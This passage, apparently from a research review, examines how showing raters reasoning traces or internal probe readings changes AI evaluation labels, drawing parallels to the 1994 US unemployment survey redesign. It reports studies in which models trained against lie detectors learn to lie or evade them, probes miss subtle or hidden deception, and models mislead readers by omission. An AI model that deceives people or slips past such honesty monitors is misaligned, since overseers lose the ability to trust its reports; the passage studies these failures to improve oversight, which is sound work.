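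Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, asked the same kind of question and got a very different result. They divided 80 people into four groups and gave them ten LSAT questions, of which the AI answered six correctly. People who saw only the AI's answers scored 48.5%, while those who also read an explanation written by the model scored 72.5%. With explanations, people agreed with right answers more often (89.2% instead of 62.5%) and found the correct answer more often when the AI was wrong (47.5% instead of 27.5%).

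It isn't clear why the two studies disagree. They used different questions, and Cohen and colleagues had only 20 people per group. An explanation written for a reader may also be easier to check than a summary of how a model worked through the problem. The type of task seems to matter too. When Cohen and colleagues gave 27 people visual puzzles, seeing the AI's answer raised their accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%. Adding an explanation, either text or a heatmap, raised their confidence but left accuracy about the same (48.8%). Checking an explanation against a visual pattern is probably harder than checking a verbal argument against the text of a question.

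### Raters who can't check the answer

Developers increasingly need labels for answers that raters couldn't have produced themselves. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) imitated this situation with science and maths problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. Their raters had finished high school but mostly couldn't solve the problems. Each judged eight AI answers, half of them wrong, and earned a bonus for every correct judgment. The study had five groups of 25 raters.

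| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Argument for the answer, written afterwards | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% |

In Palod and colleagues' study, raters who saw a full trace accepted more right answers than raters who saw only the answer, but accepted wrong answers at the same rate. These figures don't support the paper's conclusion that traces make people accept answers whether or not they are correct. That conclusion fits the one-sided argument better, since acceptance rose for both right and wrong answers.

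The researchers favour showing raters arguments for and against an answer, the only format in the table that clearly lowered acceptance of wrong answers. But each percentage comes from about 100 judgments by 25 people, so the drop from 54% to 47% could easily be chance. The rise from 60% to 75% in acceptance of right answers when raters saw a trace is more convincing, though still uncertain.

Raters judged answers less accurately when they found the trace helpful. They called it helpful in 56.5% of cases, the lowest share for any format. In those cases they accepted 86.7% of the answers and judged 55.8% correctly. In the rest they accepted only 35.6% and judged 66.7% correctly. A developer who asks raters whether a new display helps them could therefore get a misleading answer.

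### Help from a second model

A developer can also show raters reasoning from a different model that checks the answer. This is a form of amplified oversight, which uses AI to help people supervise AI. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tested it on factual claims in answers by Gemini, the company's own model. Their AI assistant searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim, and gave a verdict with a confidence score. Because the researchers could show or hide each part, this is the most informative experiment on which parts affect raters' judgments.

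On the full set of 1,918 sentences, the assistant was right 87.7% of the time, and individual raters working alone were right 75.1% of the time. Jain and colleagues therefore focused on 280 sentences where the assistant had low confidence. On these, it was right only about 60% of the time, less often than unassisted people. The researchers compared one unassisted group with nine groups that saw different versions of the assistant, with about 72 people in each group.

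Showing raters only search results and quotations worked best, raising overall accuracy from about 69% to 73.3% (p = 0.023). Raters were correct 79.3% of the time when the assistant's hidden verdict was right, compared with 71.3% for unassisted raters. They did no worse than unassisted raters when the verdict was wrong (64.0% against 61.5%).

Showing raters the assistant's reasoning and verdicts raised their accuracy to 86% on sentences the assistant got right, but they did significantly worse than unassisted raters on sentences it got wrong (p < 0.001). Since overall accuracy hardly changed, they must have judged only about 40–50% of the latter correctly. Showing the overall verdict alone, or the reasoning without any verdict, caused no significant loss of accuracy, so the combination seems to be the problem. Showing two versions of the assistant arguing for opposite verdicts neither helped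 nor harmed accuracy.

The effects changed as raters gained experience. In a later round, unassisted accuracy on the full set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Quotations no longer improved accuracy on the low-confidence sentences, and the version with reasoning, verdicts and confidence scores now lowered overall accuracy (p = 0.004). This makes it harder to adjust for a change of instrument, because the size of the adjustment may depend on how long the raters have been doing the job.

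### Trust can change without the answer changing

In Fernandes and colleagues' study, a summary raised trust without improving scores. A smaller experiment in *Seeing the Reasoning* (Sun, Wei and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the text of a trace can also affect whether people accept the same answer. In it, 68 people checked six simple factual claims with help from an AI that gave a rationale for every answer. Half of the rationales contained a deliberate mistake. In the paper's example, the AI correctly says that Miami is not on the American West Coast, but its rationale first places the city in California.

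People accepted 94% of answers with a sound rationale and 86% of answers with a flawed one. If the answer is right, as in the Miami example, rejecting it because of its rationale makes the label a less accurate judgment of the answer. Rejecting it might still be sensible, since sloppy reasoning is a reason to worry about the model's next answer.

Sun and colleagues also varied one sentence at the end of the rationale. People accepted 96% of answers when the model said it was confident, 91% when it said nothing about confidence, and 84% when it expressed doubt. This 12-point range is larger than the 8-point difference made by a factual mistake in the rationale. Showing the rationale at once, after a delay, or only when people clicked made no significant difference. However, each format had only about 23 people, and all of them could see a rationale, so the study doesn't show what happens when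 a developer adds one.

### The format people prefer

*Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) is the only one of these studies that collected preference votes, and people voted on how the reasoning was laid out. Fifty people saw the same problems worked out in six formats, including plain step-by-step reasoning, a plan followed by its execution, and a series of smaller subproblems. All the original solutions reached the right answer. For part of the study, the researchers inserted a single error into some of them and asked people to find it.

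| Format | Overall preference | Found the inserted error | Saw an error in a sound trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain steps | 22% | 95.5% | 7.7% |
| Plan, then execution | 26% | 57.1% | 19.2% |
| Subproblems | 22% | 90.5% | 20.8% |

The planned format got the most votes, but people found far fewer errors in it than in plain steps. People most often named subproblems as the best format for critical evaluation, but it produced the most false alarms. Each person judged each format only once in this task, so 7.7% and 20.8% probably represent two people and five. The difference in errors found between plain steps and the planned format is much larger and harder to dismiss.

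These votes don't show whether a trace changes which answer wins, but they suggest how it could. If people like an orderly plan, and two answers come with differently organised traces, that preference may influence the vote.

### When the rater is another model

Many preference labels now come from language models, and developers can easily add a reasoning trace to a model's prompt. Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) tested ten models as judges, with and without the trace, in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*. Like the raters in the human studies, the models judged whether answers were correct, not which answers they preferred. The answers came mainly from Qwen3-8B, a small open model that got only 23.2% right on one set of 500 factual questions.

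When the judge was Qwen3-8B itself, the trace made it much more lenient, raising the share of wrong answers it accepted from 50% to 86%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 became much stricter with the trace. It accepted 8% of the wrong answers, down from 29%, but also rejected 44% of the right ones, up from 9%. (The paper reports these errors as shares of all 500 answers; the figures here are shares of the wrong or right ones.) Claude's overall accuracy still rose from 75.8% to 84.0% because most of the answers were wrong.

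Adding traces to the prompt therefore raised the share of accepted answers from 58% to 88% with one judge and lowered it from 43% to 19% with another. A developer who added traces and switched judges at the same time could not separate the two effects. When the traces came from DeepSeek-V3.1, a stronger model, every judge, including the strongest, accepted more answers with the trace than without it.

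A judge's accuracy can also improve just because it accepts nearly every answer, if most of the answers are right. On GSM8K, a set of primary school maths problems, 94% of Qwen3-8B's answers were right. Showing the same model the trace when it judged these answers raised its accuracy from 75.2% to 94.6%, but it then accepted 99% of them, and accepting all of them would have given an accuracy of 94%.

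Tu and colleagues then inserted four true but irrelevant statements into the traces, such as how long the Earth takes to orbit the Sun, without changing the answers. GPT-4o's acceptance rate fell from 48.6% to 18.4% when the statements came at the start of the trace, and to 39.2% when they came at the end. Its judgments therefore depended on more than whether the answer was correct. All the judges date from 2025 or earlier, and current models may be harder to mislead, but the study gives no reason to assume that they ignore the trace.

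Judges can also learn only so much from the text of a trace. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) measured how much each step of a trace mattered by restarting the model many times from just before and just after it. In one maths solution, two steps looked almost identical, each raising the possibility of an earlier mistake. One had no effect on the chance of reaching the final answer, while the other raised it from about 52% to 94%. Capable language models identified the steps that mattered better than a simple baseline did, but fell well short of what was possible. Training a model for this task helped a lot when the final answer was wrong and much less when it was right. A judge may therefore reward an impressive step that made no difference to the answer.

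### What a visible trace does to a dataset

A reasoning trace can affect labels in three ways. First, it can add information, as when a rater spots a wrong calculation and correctly rejects the answer. A developer can then pool old and new labels and give the new ones more weight, as with the medication-dose aid in the first section.

A reasoning trace can also change how raters weigh what they already know. A confident closing sentence adds little evidence about whether Miami is on the West Coast, but it makes people more willing to accept the answer. In the survey model from the first section, this is a change in the instrument's bias that varies by response, because some traces sound more confident than others.

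Raters who can see a model's reasoning may start to judge the reasoning itself. They might mark an answer down because the reasoning is clumsy, or flag a harmless refusal because the reasoning describes something dangerous. Their ratings then measure something different from ratings made without the reasoning, and collecting more labels of the same kind won't fix the mismatch.

Even a helpful trace can break a time series. Suppose raters accept right and wrong answers at the rates that Palod and colleagues found, and a developer uses the share of accepted answers to track its models:

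| Share of answers that are right | Accepted without a trace | Accepted with a trace | Jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 54.8% | 56.1% | 1.3 points |
| 50% | 57.3% | 64.5% | 7.2 points |
| 90% | 59.8% | 72.9% | 13.1 points |

The jump is larger for better models, because in that study the trace increased acceptance of right answers only. A developer who measured the jump on an old, weak model and subtracted it from a new, better model's score would subtract too little. These acceptance rates are uncertain and would differ for other tasks, but the problem arises whenever a trace affects right and wrong answers differently.

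If seeing the reasoning raises both answers' scores equally, preference labels won't change, as explained in the first section. An equal increase is more plausible when both answers come from the same model and their traces have a similar style than when one model writes tidy plans and the other rambles, or when only one reveals its reasoning. The experiments on single answers give good reason to expect some winners to change, but a developer can't use them to determine how many.

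### Separate safety labels for the trace and the answer

The effect of having raters judge the trace is easier to see with safety labels, because several research teams have labelled the trace and the final answer separately. *SafeChain* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) did this for DeepSeek's R1 family on two sets of harmful or manipulative prompts, StrongReject and WildJailbreak. *Trade-offs in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) has similar figures for four text models, and *Think in Safety* (2025) for five models that also accept images.

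| Responses | Labels differ | Unsafe trace, safe answer | Safe trace, unsafe answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 family, StrongReject | 24% | 22% | 2% |
| R1 family, WildJailbreak | 15% | 8% | 7% |
| Four text models | 7–26% | 6–17% | 1–8% |
| Five image-and-text models | 35–51% | 4–14% | 29–47% |

The direction of the mismatch varies as much as its overall rate. On StrongReject, nearly all the mismatches are safe-looking answers that follow an unsafe trace, for instance because the model works through a harmful request and then refuses it. In the image-and-text models, the mismatch is usually a harmful-looking answer after a harmless-looking trace. Labels for the trace and the answer are therefore poor substitutes for each other, and swapping them can cause errors in either direction.

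Similar totals can hide these mismatches. On WildJailbreak, 45% of traces and 43% of answers were unsafe, but the two labels differed for 15% of responses. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that 46% of traces and 45% of answers were unsafe in a newer dataset of the same name, which has 5,000 responses to English and Chinese prompts. Those similar totals could also hide mismatches.

The mismatch rates are rough, partly because software did much of the labelling. Jiang and colleagues used Llama-Guard, a safety classifier that agreed with human labels on 88% of whole responses in their own test. But Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *ReasoningShield* that four versions of Llama-Guard did worse on traces than on answers. On outputs from the model Grok-3, the newest version's F1 score fell from 44.7 for answers to 29.3 for traces. Some of the apparent mismatches on StrongReject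 and WildJailbreak are therefore probably classifier errors. Human experts seem to do better. The three safety researchers who labelled the ReasoningShield test set agreed well with each other on traces (kappa 0.75).

Suppose a developer's old labels covered only the answer, and raters who can now see the trace mark a response as unsafe if either part is. The share of unsafe responses would rise from 37% to 59% on StrongReject and from 43% to 51% on WildJailbreak, with no change in the model. For QVQ-Preview, one of the image-and-text models, it would rise from 71% to 75%. The increase always equals the share of responses with an unsafe trace and a safe answer, so a developer can estimate it if raters label the two parts separately, but not from a single label for the whole response.

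Even labels explicitly about the trace can come from different instruments. The ReasoningShield labels are for a question and a trace, without the final answer. For TRACE, three language models received the question, trace and answer together and labelled each part by majority vote. *GuardTrace-VL* (2025) describes a detector for image-and-text models that assesses the question, trace and answer as a unit. A labeller who knows that the model finally refused may be more forgiving of what came before, or may notice a danger that the trace only hinted at. Before pooling such datasets, a developer would need to know what the labellers could see as well as which part they labelled.

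## What changes when labels draw on readings from inside the model?

A probe's reading is a number computed from the model's internal activations. Raters can read a reasoning trace and judge it for themselves, but they usually see nothing they can check a probe's reading against. The probe becomes part of the rating instrument whether a developer shows the number to raters, uses it to decide which answers get a closer review, or trains on it directly without raters.

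### How a probe turns activations into a number

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token (a word or part of a word). To train a linear probe, a developer starts with responses that already have labels, such as honest or deceptive. It runs each response through the model and records the activations at a chosen layer and position. It then fits a logistic regression, which finds a weight for each number in the list so that the weighted sum is high for deceptive responses and low for honest ones. The reading for a new response is

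$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + c)}}$$

where $h$ is the list of activations, $w$ the weights and $c$ a constant. The reading lies between 0 and 1, and the developer picks a threshold above which it counts as a flag.

In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) trained probes of this kind on Gemma-3-1B, a small Google model. For each probe, they had the model reply to 500 toxic comments, averaged the activations over each reply, and took the labels from an existing text classifier. They tried all 34 layers, kept the one that worked best on held-out replies, and used 50 replies to set the threshold. Changing any of these choices could change the reading for the same reply.

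Changing only the threshold can greatly change how many false claims a probe catches. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested a probe for false claims in the reports that AI agents write about their own work. With the threshold set to raise a false alarm on 1% of neutral turns, the probe caught 7 of the 37 runs that contained a false claim. At 2% it caught 21, and at 5% all 37. Published thresholds can also be wrong. In *Did you lie?* (2026), Cooney, Africa and Irving replicated a lie detector whose developers had claimed that it caught at least 96% of lies with 1% false alarms. They found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold, and correcting it lowered the detection rate to 73.2%.

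### Showing the reading to a rater

Searches of the preprint literature found no study in which people labelled a model's answers while seeing a probe's reading, though one may exist elsewhere. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024), 19 people used a chatbot while a live display showed what the chatbot had internally inferred about them. Ordinary users can evidently work with such a display, but the researchers collected no preference labels.

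The closest evidence comes from a study of lies told by people. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025), 373 people read ten written statements about events such as a car accident, half of which were lies. Each statement appeared with a verdict from a made-up AI lie detector, on a scale from certain lie to certain truth, and people gave their own judgment on the same scale. The detector was right 89% of the time for one group and 54% of the time for the other.

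The verdicts clearly influenced people. The chance that they rated a true statement as more truthful than a lie was 76% with the good detector and 57% with the poor one. But the good detector scored 90% by itself, so people would have done better to copy it. They were especially unwilling to accept "lie" verdicts. On a 100-point scale, they moved these an average of 19 points towards truth, but moved "truth" verdicts only 5 points towards deception.

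People also disagreed more with "lie" verdicts as the detector's stated confidence rose. Some of this is arithmetic, since someone who rates near the middle of the scale is further from an extreme verdict than from a mild one. But the same arithmetic applies to "truth" verdicts, where the size of the disagreement didn't grow significantly, so reluctance to call someone a liar probably contributes too. Raters may be less reluctant to call a chatbot a liar. Still, a developer can't predict from a probe's accuracy how much its readings will change raters' labels.

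### Sending flagged answers to a closer review

A developer can also hide the reading from raters and use it to choose who judges each answer. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) tested this approach, and *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) extended it to larger models. Both studies simulated the raters with a formula, so they show the effects of a given labelling rule but not how human raters would behave.

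The main dataset, DolusChat, has about 65,000 examples. Each gives the model several facts, at least one of them awkward, and then a question. In one example, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened. The example includes two answers, one admitting the problem and one denying it.

Cundy and Gleave trained a lie detector (a linear probe) on 5% of the examples, using the known truth. For the rest, a cheap rater who tended to prefer lies judged the answers the detector did not flag, and an expensive rater who preferred the truth judged the flagged ones. The researchers then trained language models on the resulting preferences.

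How often the trained model lied depended on the detector and the training method. Under reinforcement learning, which scores the model on answers it writes during training, the model lied in 8% of its answers when the detector caught 95% of lies, and in 93% when the detector caught 57%. A method that learns only from the fixed pairs produced a model that lied in 15% of its answers, with a detector that caught 82% of lies. In the later study, with a detector set to catch 99% of lies, undetected lies made up 34% of answers from the smallest Llama model and 14% from the largest.

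Cundy and Gleave say that giving raters a "deception alarm" is equivalent to this set-up, with the same person as both the cheap and the expensive rater. That holds only if the alarm reliably makes credulous raters careful. If people discount accusations as they did in Loconte and colleagues' experiment, the two set-ups would produce different labels from the same detector.

The two studies' deception rates are also hard to compare because Hollinsworth and colleagues rewrote the instructions for the language model that judged whether answers were deceptive. On the same prompts, the new instructions raised the share of answers judged deceptive from 23.5% to 30.0% for the original model and from 57.5% to 74.0% for one of the trained models. A person who reviewed the trained model's disputed answers agreed with the judgments made under the new instructions in 28 of 33 cases. The new instructions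 were probably better, but subtracting the original model's 6.5-point increase would not have made the trained model's scores comparable.

### A better detector changes the labels

The simulated raters choose between answers according to the Bradley-Terry formula from the first section. A truthful answer scores 1, an unflagged lie 2 and a flagged lie −1. An unflagged lie is therefore ahead of the truth by 1 and wins about 73% of the time, while a flagged lie is behind by 2 and wins about 12%. (Cundy and Gleave print 5% for flagged lies, but their own scores and formula give 12%, as in the later study.)

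Suppose every pair has one truthful answer and one lie, and the detector never flags a truthful answer. If it catches a share $t$ of the lies, the share of pairs in which the lie wins is

$$0.73(1 - t) + 0.12t$$

| Lies caught | Pairs in which the lie wins |
|---|---|
| None | 73% |
| 60% | 36% |
| 80% | 24% |
| 90% | 18% |
| 99% | 13% |

The answers and the raters' standards are the same in every row. If a developer replaced a detector that caught 60% of lies with one that caught 90%, lies would win half as often, even though the rating page had not changed. A new probe version, or a new threshold for the same probe, is therefore a change of instrument.

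Like the table in the first section's example, this change affects only one answer in the pair, so it doesn't cancel out. Suppose only the new detector catches a certain lie, and the lie's gap over the truth is +1 in the old labels and −2 in the new ones. A reward model trained on an equal mix of the two would learn a gap of about −0.3.

In the standard version, false alarms don't affect labels, because the expensive rater gives a truthful answer the same score as the cheap one would. They do affect labels in SOLiD-Defer, a cheaper version that scores every flagged answer −1 without review. Using an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, Hollinsworth and colleagues applied a detector trained on another dataset to DolusChat. At the setting that caught 99% of lies, it flagged about half of the truthful answers. If flags on the two answers in a pair are independent, lies would win about 31% of pairs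 instead of 13%. Even so, models trained with SOLiD-Defer were about as honest as those trained with the standard version. As with the tweet classifiers in the second section, a large change in labels doesn't always cause an equally large change in the model trained on them.

An average catch rate can hide big differences between kinds of lie. When the researchers had Llama models write the deceptive answers, most came from models instructed to deceive, but a few hundred came from models given no such instruction. The detector flagged only 9% of these spontaneous lies from the 8-billion-parameter model and 2% from the 70-billion-parameter one. Under the labelling rule, these lies would be preferred to the truthful answer 68% and 72% of the time, respectively, almost as often as with no detector. Many of them were subtle, and some disclosed the awkward fact nearly as plainly as the truthful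 answer did. A detector like this would change many of the labels on blatant lies but hardly any on subtle ones.

### Using the reading as the reward

Wehner and Fritz used probe readings instead of a rater to choose preference pairs. Their model wrote five replies to each toxic comment, and they labelled the reply with the lowest probe reading as preferred and the one with the highest as rejected. Training on these pairs reduced the share of toxic replies from 23% to 14%. Training on pairs chosen by a text classifier reduced it to 11%, but the same classifier scored the test, which favours the model trained on its labels. The researchers trained each version only once and tested it on 100 comments.

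Prasad, Watts and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire used probes to reduce false claims in long factual answers from Gemma-3-12B (*Features as Rewards*, 2026). They had Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model with web search, pick out the claims in Gemma's answers and grade them. They then trained probes on Gemma's activations to locate claims and predict the grades. When a probe flags a claim as probably false, Gemma has to keep, retract or correct it. Further probes, trained to imitate Gemini's grades for retractions and corrections, score the result. The reward is this score multiplied by ratings of how readable and relevant the text is.

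The full system produced 58% fewer false claims than the original model, but only 10 of those percentage points came from the trained model making fewer false claims in the first place. Another 35 came from corrections inserted as the model wrote, which made the rest of the answer more accurate, and 13 came from the corrections themselves. These figures also rely on picking the best of 32 attempts at each correction. The researchers spent about $3,800 on rewards for the first 300 training steps and estimate that using Gemini instead would have cost about $344,000. However, Gemini also graded the final test, so any consistent error it makes would affect both the reward and the measured improvement.

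### Has the construct changed?

Arguably, the old labels measured whether an answer seems honest to a reader, while probe-based labels measure whether it matches what the model represents internally. A model that has learned a wrong date and repeats it gives a false answer that still matches its internal representation. A model can also mislead in ways that readers miss. In *What the model knows but does not say* (2026), two physicians read a sample of 234 medical answers, including some from a model that researchers had manipulated to leave out signs of disease. The physicians flagged almost none of these omissions, but a readout of the model's internal state detected them.

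Sending flagged answers to a better rater doesn't by itself change the construct. In DolusChat, a deceptive answer is one that contradicts the facts in the prompt, and a careful reader of the prompt can see the contradiction. The detector only determines which rater labels the answer. A developer can test whether the construct has changed by giving careful raters the full prompt without the detector's reading. If their labels match those from the new procedure, the construct is still honesty as a reader would judge it, and the procedure has only reduced errors.

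A rater who sees the reading might mark an answer as dishonest because it led them to check the text and they found a problem there, or just because the reading is high. In the second case the label is a copy of the reading, so it would be a mistake to count it as a separate human judgment. Asking raters to point to the misleading passage would help separate the two cases, although a lie by omission may leave no passage to point to.

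A label set by the reading alone is only weak evidence of what the model represents, because a probe learns to predict whatever labels its developer trained it on. The probes in *Features as Rewards* predict Gemini's grades, and those of Wehner and Fritz predict a text classifier's verdicts, so both still measure a judgment about text, with less computation. The evidence is weaker still in the AgentDecept study. Zhang and colleagues ran transcripts from other models, including Google's Gemini, through GLM-4.7-Flash, an open-weight model, and trained the probe on GLM's activations. Its readings describe how GLM processes Gemini's report, not what Gemini represented when writing it.

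To justify the stronger description, a developer needs separate evidence of what the model represents. *Telling FIBS* (2026) describes one way to get it. The researchers asked a model a multiple-choice question ten times without pressure and kept the question only if the model gave the same answer every time. They then added a hint that pushed the model to a different answer, and counted that answer as deceptive because it differed from the earlier one, whether or not either was correct. They also removed responses that mentioned the source of the hint, so that the text wouldn't reveal the deception. Success on this test is better evidence that a probe tracks what the model represents, but it isn't conclusive, since a hint might really change the model's view of the question.

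Cooney and colleagues ran a harder test, on 13 models they had trained to hide something. One model, for example, uses feminine grammar when it translates for a user it takes to be a woman, but denies knowing her gender when she asks. A standard probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on ordinary lies that a prompt had called for, but only 0.52 on the trained models, where guessing gives 0.50. A probe applied after the model was asked "did you lie?" reached 0.65. A language model that read the reasoning trace reached 0.82, partly because the researchers had kept only examples in which the trace showed the hidden belief.

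Cooney and colleagues conclude that current lie detectors can't support high-confidence claims about what models believe. For now, it is safer to describe a probe-based label by what the probe learned to predict, and to store it separately from human labels of honesty. If both were called "honesty", someone might pool them later.

### Recomputing readings for old responses

A developer who adopts or updates a probe will often want readings for responses collected earlier. It can get them by running the old text through the model again and recording the activations, but only if it kept the model's weights and the full text. The activations at each token depend on everything before it, so the developer needs any system prompt, earlier turns and hidden reasoning, and the formatting that separates them, as well as the questions and answers. Even a complete transcript is not enough if it came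 from a commercial model whose weights the developer never had. A developer who saved the original activations can apply a new probe to them without rerunning the model, but only at the layers and positions saved.

Readings can sometimes come from a closely related model instead of the one that wrote the text. Hollinsworth and colleagues scored their newly trained models' answers with the original model's activations, then again with a probe trained on the new models' activations. The rates of undetected deception hardly changed. Prasad and colleagues likewise found that their reward probes worked about as well on the trained model as on the original. In both studies, though, the trained model came from the original, so the results give little support for using an unrelated model. Training on probe-based labels can also alter what the probe detects, so a developer should repeat the comparison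 after each round.

How much of an old dataset a developer can repair with new readings depends on how the readings enter the labels. If the reading alone sets the label, the developer can relabel everything, and can apply a new threshold without running the model again if it saved the raw readings. If the reading determines who reviews an answer, some answers need a new review. For example, an archive might hold 10,000 pairs with one lie each. If the old detector caught 60% of the lies and a new one catches 90%, including all of those, expensive raters would have to review 3,000 newly flagged lies, plus any new false alarms. If raters saw the old reading while they judged, the developer can't tell from a new reading how they would have responded to it, and would have to ask people to rate the answers again.

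## How do statistical agencies measure the break that a redesign causes?

Statistical offices face the same problem as a developer that changes its rating page. They publish figures such as the unemployment rate for decades, and occasionally they rewrite the questions or replace home visits with phone calls. If the next figure jumps, the cause could be the economy or the redesign. Van den Brakel and colleagues, whose model of survey answers appeared in the first section, describe three ways to estimate the discontinuity, which is the part of the jump caused by the redesign. Which one an office uses depends mostly on what changed and on its budget.

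### Three ways to estimate the jump

If the raw answers suit both procedures, the office can process the same records in the old way and the new way and compare the results. Most European countries did this when a new classification of industries replaced the old one, giving businesses a code under both systems for a year or two. This costs less than new interviews. The main risks are that the records lack something the new procedure needs, or that some of the new categories contain too few businesses for a reliable estimate. A developer can likewise apply a new scoring rule or probe threshold to old data.

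If a redesign affects what people answer, the agency needs a parallel run, in which some people answer the old questionnaire and others answer the new one over the same period. Ideally, the agency assigns people at random, so that the questionnaire is the only systematic difference between the groups. The estimate of the break is ready as soon as the interviews end, and if the new questionnaire turns out badly, the agency still has figures from the old one. However, a parallel run is expensive, and one that is too small may miss a break that matters.

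Australia's statistics office calculated what a parallel run would require for its labour force survey. It wanted an 80% chance of detecting a jump of 2.5%, or about 19,500 people, in the number of unemployed. At the usual 5% significance level, the detectable jump is about 2.8 times the standard error, so the standard error could be no more than 0.9%. To reach that precision, the office would have had to run both versions of the survey at full size for 18 months.

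An office that can't afford any overlap can estimate the jump from the series itself, with a model such as

$$y_t = L_t + S_t + \beta x_t + e_t$$

Here $y_t$ is the published figure for month $t$, $L_t$ the trend, $S_t$ the seasonal pattern and $e_t$ random error. $x_t$ is 0 before the changeover and 1 afterwards, so $\beta$ is the discontinuity. This method needs no extra interviews, but it assumes that the trend would have continued undisturbed. If a recession began in the same month as the new questionnaire, the estimate of $\beta$ would include the rise in unemployment that the recession caused. The first estimates are also unstable, and the office has no figures from the old instrument to use if the new one fails.

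Agencies can combine a small parallel run with a time-series model. In simulations for the Australian survey, running the new version at half size for 18 months gave a standard error of 1.38%. Nine more months of data, collected after the changeover, reduced it to the required 0.9%. With no parallel run, the standard error levelled off at about 1.2%, above the target.

Van den Brakel and colleagues insist that the new instrument stay unchanged during a parallel run. If the agency rewrites a confusing question halfway through, the run estimates the break caused by a questionnaire that will never go into use, and agencies can seldom afford a second run. They should therefore find and fix such problems in smaller pilots first.

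An agency must also decide whether to measure the total break or the effect of each change. Testing every change separately splits the sample into many small groups, so agencies usually compare the full old design with the full new one.

### The American unemployment survey of 1994

The official US unemployment rate comes from the Current Population Survey, a monthly survey of about 60,000 households. Its questions hardly changed from 1967 until January 1994, when two government agencies replaced them with a questionnaire that interviewers read from laptops. The redesign took eight years.

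To see what the change would do, the agencies had already given the new questionnaire to a separate sample of 12,000 households from July 1992 to December 1993. Cohany, Polivka and Rothgeb report in *Revisions in the Current Population Survey Effective January 1994* that the unemployment rate during 1993 averaged 0.5 percentage points higher in this parallel survey than in the regular one. The Bureau of Labor Statistics told users to expect a rise of about that size, or 0.56 points after allowing for other differences, such as new population weights.

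In January 1994 the regular households switched to the new questionnaire, and the parallel households switched to the old one, which they answered until May. If the new questionnaire raised the unemployment rate by half a point, the regular survey should now have shown the higher rate, but the rate remained higher in the parallel survey. Polivka and Miller (1998), in *The CPS after the Redesign*, concluded that something about the parallel survey probably raised its rate whichever questionnaire it used.

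Their additive model, in slightly simplified notation, is

$$Y_{it} = \mu_t + \lambda_i + m_{it} + e_{it}$$

where $Y_{it}$ is the unemployment rate in survey $i$ in month $t$, $\mu_t$ is the true rate, $\lambda_i$ is the effect of being in that survey, $m_{it}$ is the effect of the method in use and $e_{it}$ is sampling error. They measured everything relative to the regular survey with the old method, which leaves two unknowns: $\lambda$ for the parallel survey and $m$ for the new method.

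| Period | Regular survey | Parallel survey | Expected gap (parallel minus regular) |
|---|---|---|---|
| To December 1993 | Old method | New method | $\lambda + m$ |
| January to May 1994 | New method | Old method | $\lambda - m$ |

The true rate cancels out of each gap because both surveys cover the same months. Before the swap there is only one gap, and more data from that period could not separate $\lambda$ from $m$. Once the swap provides a second gap, $\lambda$ is the average of the two gaps and $m$ is half the difference between them.

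Polivka and Miller estimated the effect of the new method at 0.079 points, with a standard error of 0.076, so the true effect probably lies between about −0.07 and 0.23. The estimated effect of the parallel survey was 0.41 points. These estimates imply a gap of 0.49 before the swap and 0.33 after it, so most of the predicted rise did not come from the questionnaire.

Supervisors suggested that this happened because interviewers on the parallel survey had fewer households each, so they had more time to pursue people who hadn't responded, and their supervisors had more time to monitor the work. The samples also differed, and people may have behaved differently because they knew they were in an experiment. A developer that tries a new page on a small, closely supervised team and compares the results with those of its ordinary raters could make the same mistake. It could avoid this by randomly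 assigning its ordinary raters to the old and new pages, or at least detect it by having the two teams swap pages.

The swap alone doesn't prove that the new method had little effect. The calculation also assumes that each method worked the same way before and after January 1994. Polivka and Miller mention two other sets of assumptions that would fit the data, both without a parallel survey effect. Working these through with their estimates gives very different answers:

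| Assumption | Effect of the new method |
|---|---|
| Both methods worked the same way throughout, and the parallel survey had an effect of its own | +0.08 |
| No parallel survey effect, and the new method worked the same way throughout | +0.49, but the old method read 0.82 higher in 1994 than before |
| No parallel survey effect, and the old method worked the same way throughout | +0.49 in 1993, then −0.33 in 1994 |

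The first row is by far the most believable. The agencies had tried hard to apply each method consistently, and it is hard to see why either would suddenly change so much. Polivka and Miller also cite a separate estimate, from payroll data and unemployment insurance claims, that the changes raised the rate by about 0.08 points. That figure includes the new population weights, which by themselves added about 0.10 points to the 1993 rate, so it matches the first row less closely than it appears to, but it still suggests a small effect.

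Three quarters of the households interviewed in January 1994 had answered the other questionnaire in December, which might have influenced their answers. If it had, the gap between the surveys should have shrunk or reversed as new households joined, but by May it had done neither.

### Large changes behind a small average

The overall unemployment rate barely changed, but many of the figures behind it changed more. The last column of this table shows the 1993 figures adjusted by Polivka and Miller's factors.

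| Measure | Old method, 1993 | Factor | Implied by new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate, everyone | 6.8% | 1.01 | 6.9% |
| Unemployment rate, men of 65 and over | 3.2% | 1.69 | 5.4% |
| Share of the unemployed re-entering the labour market | 24.6% | 1.31 | 32.2% |
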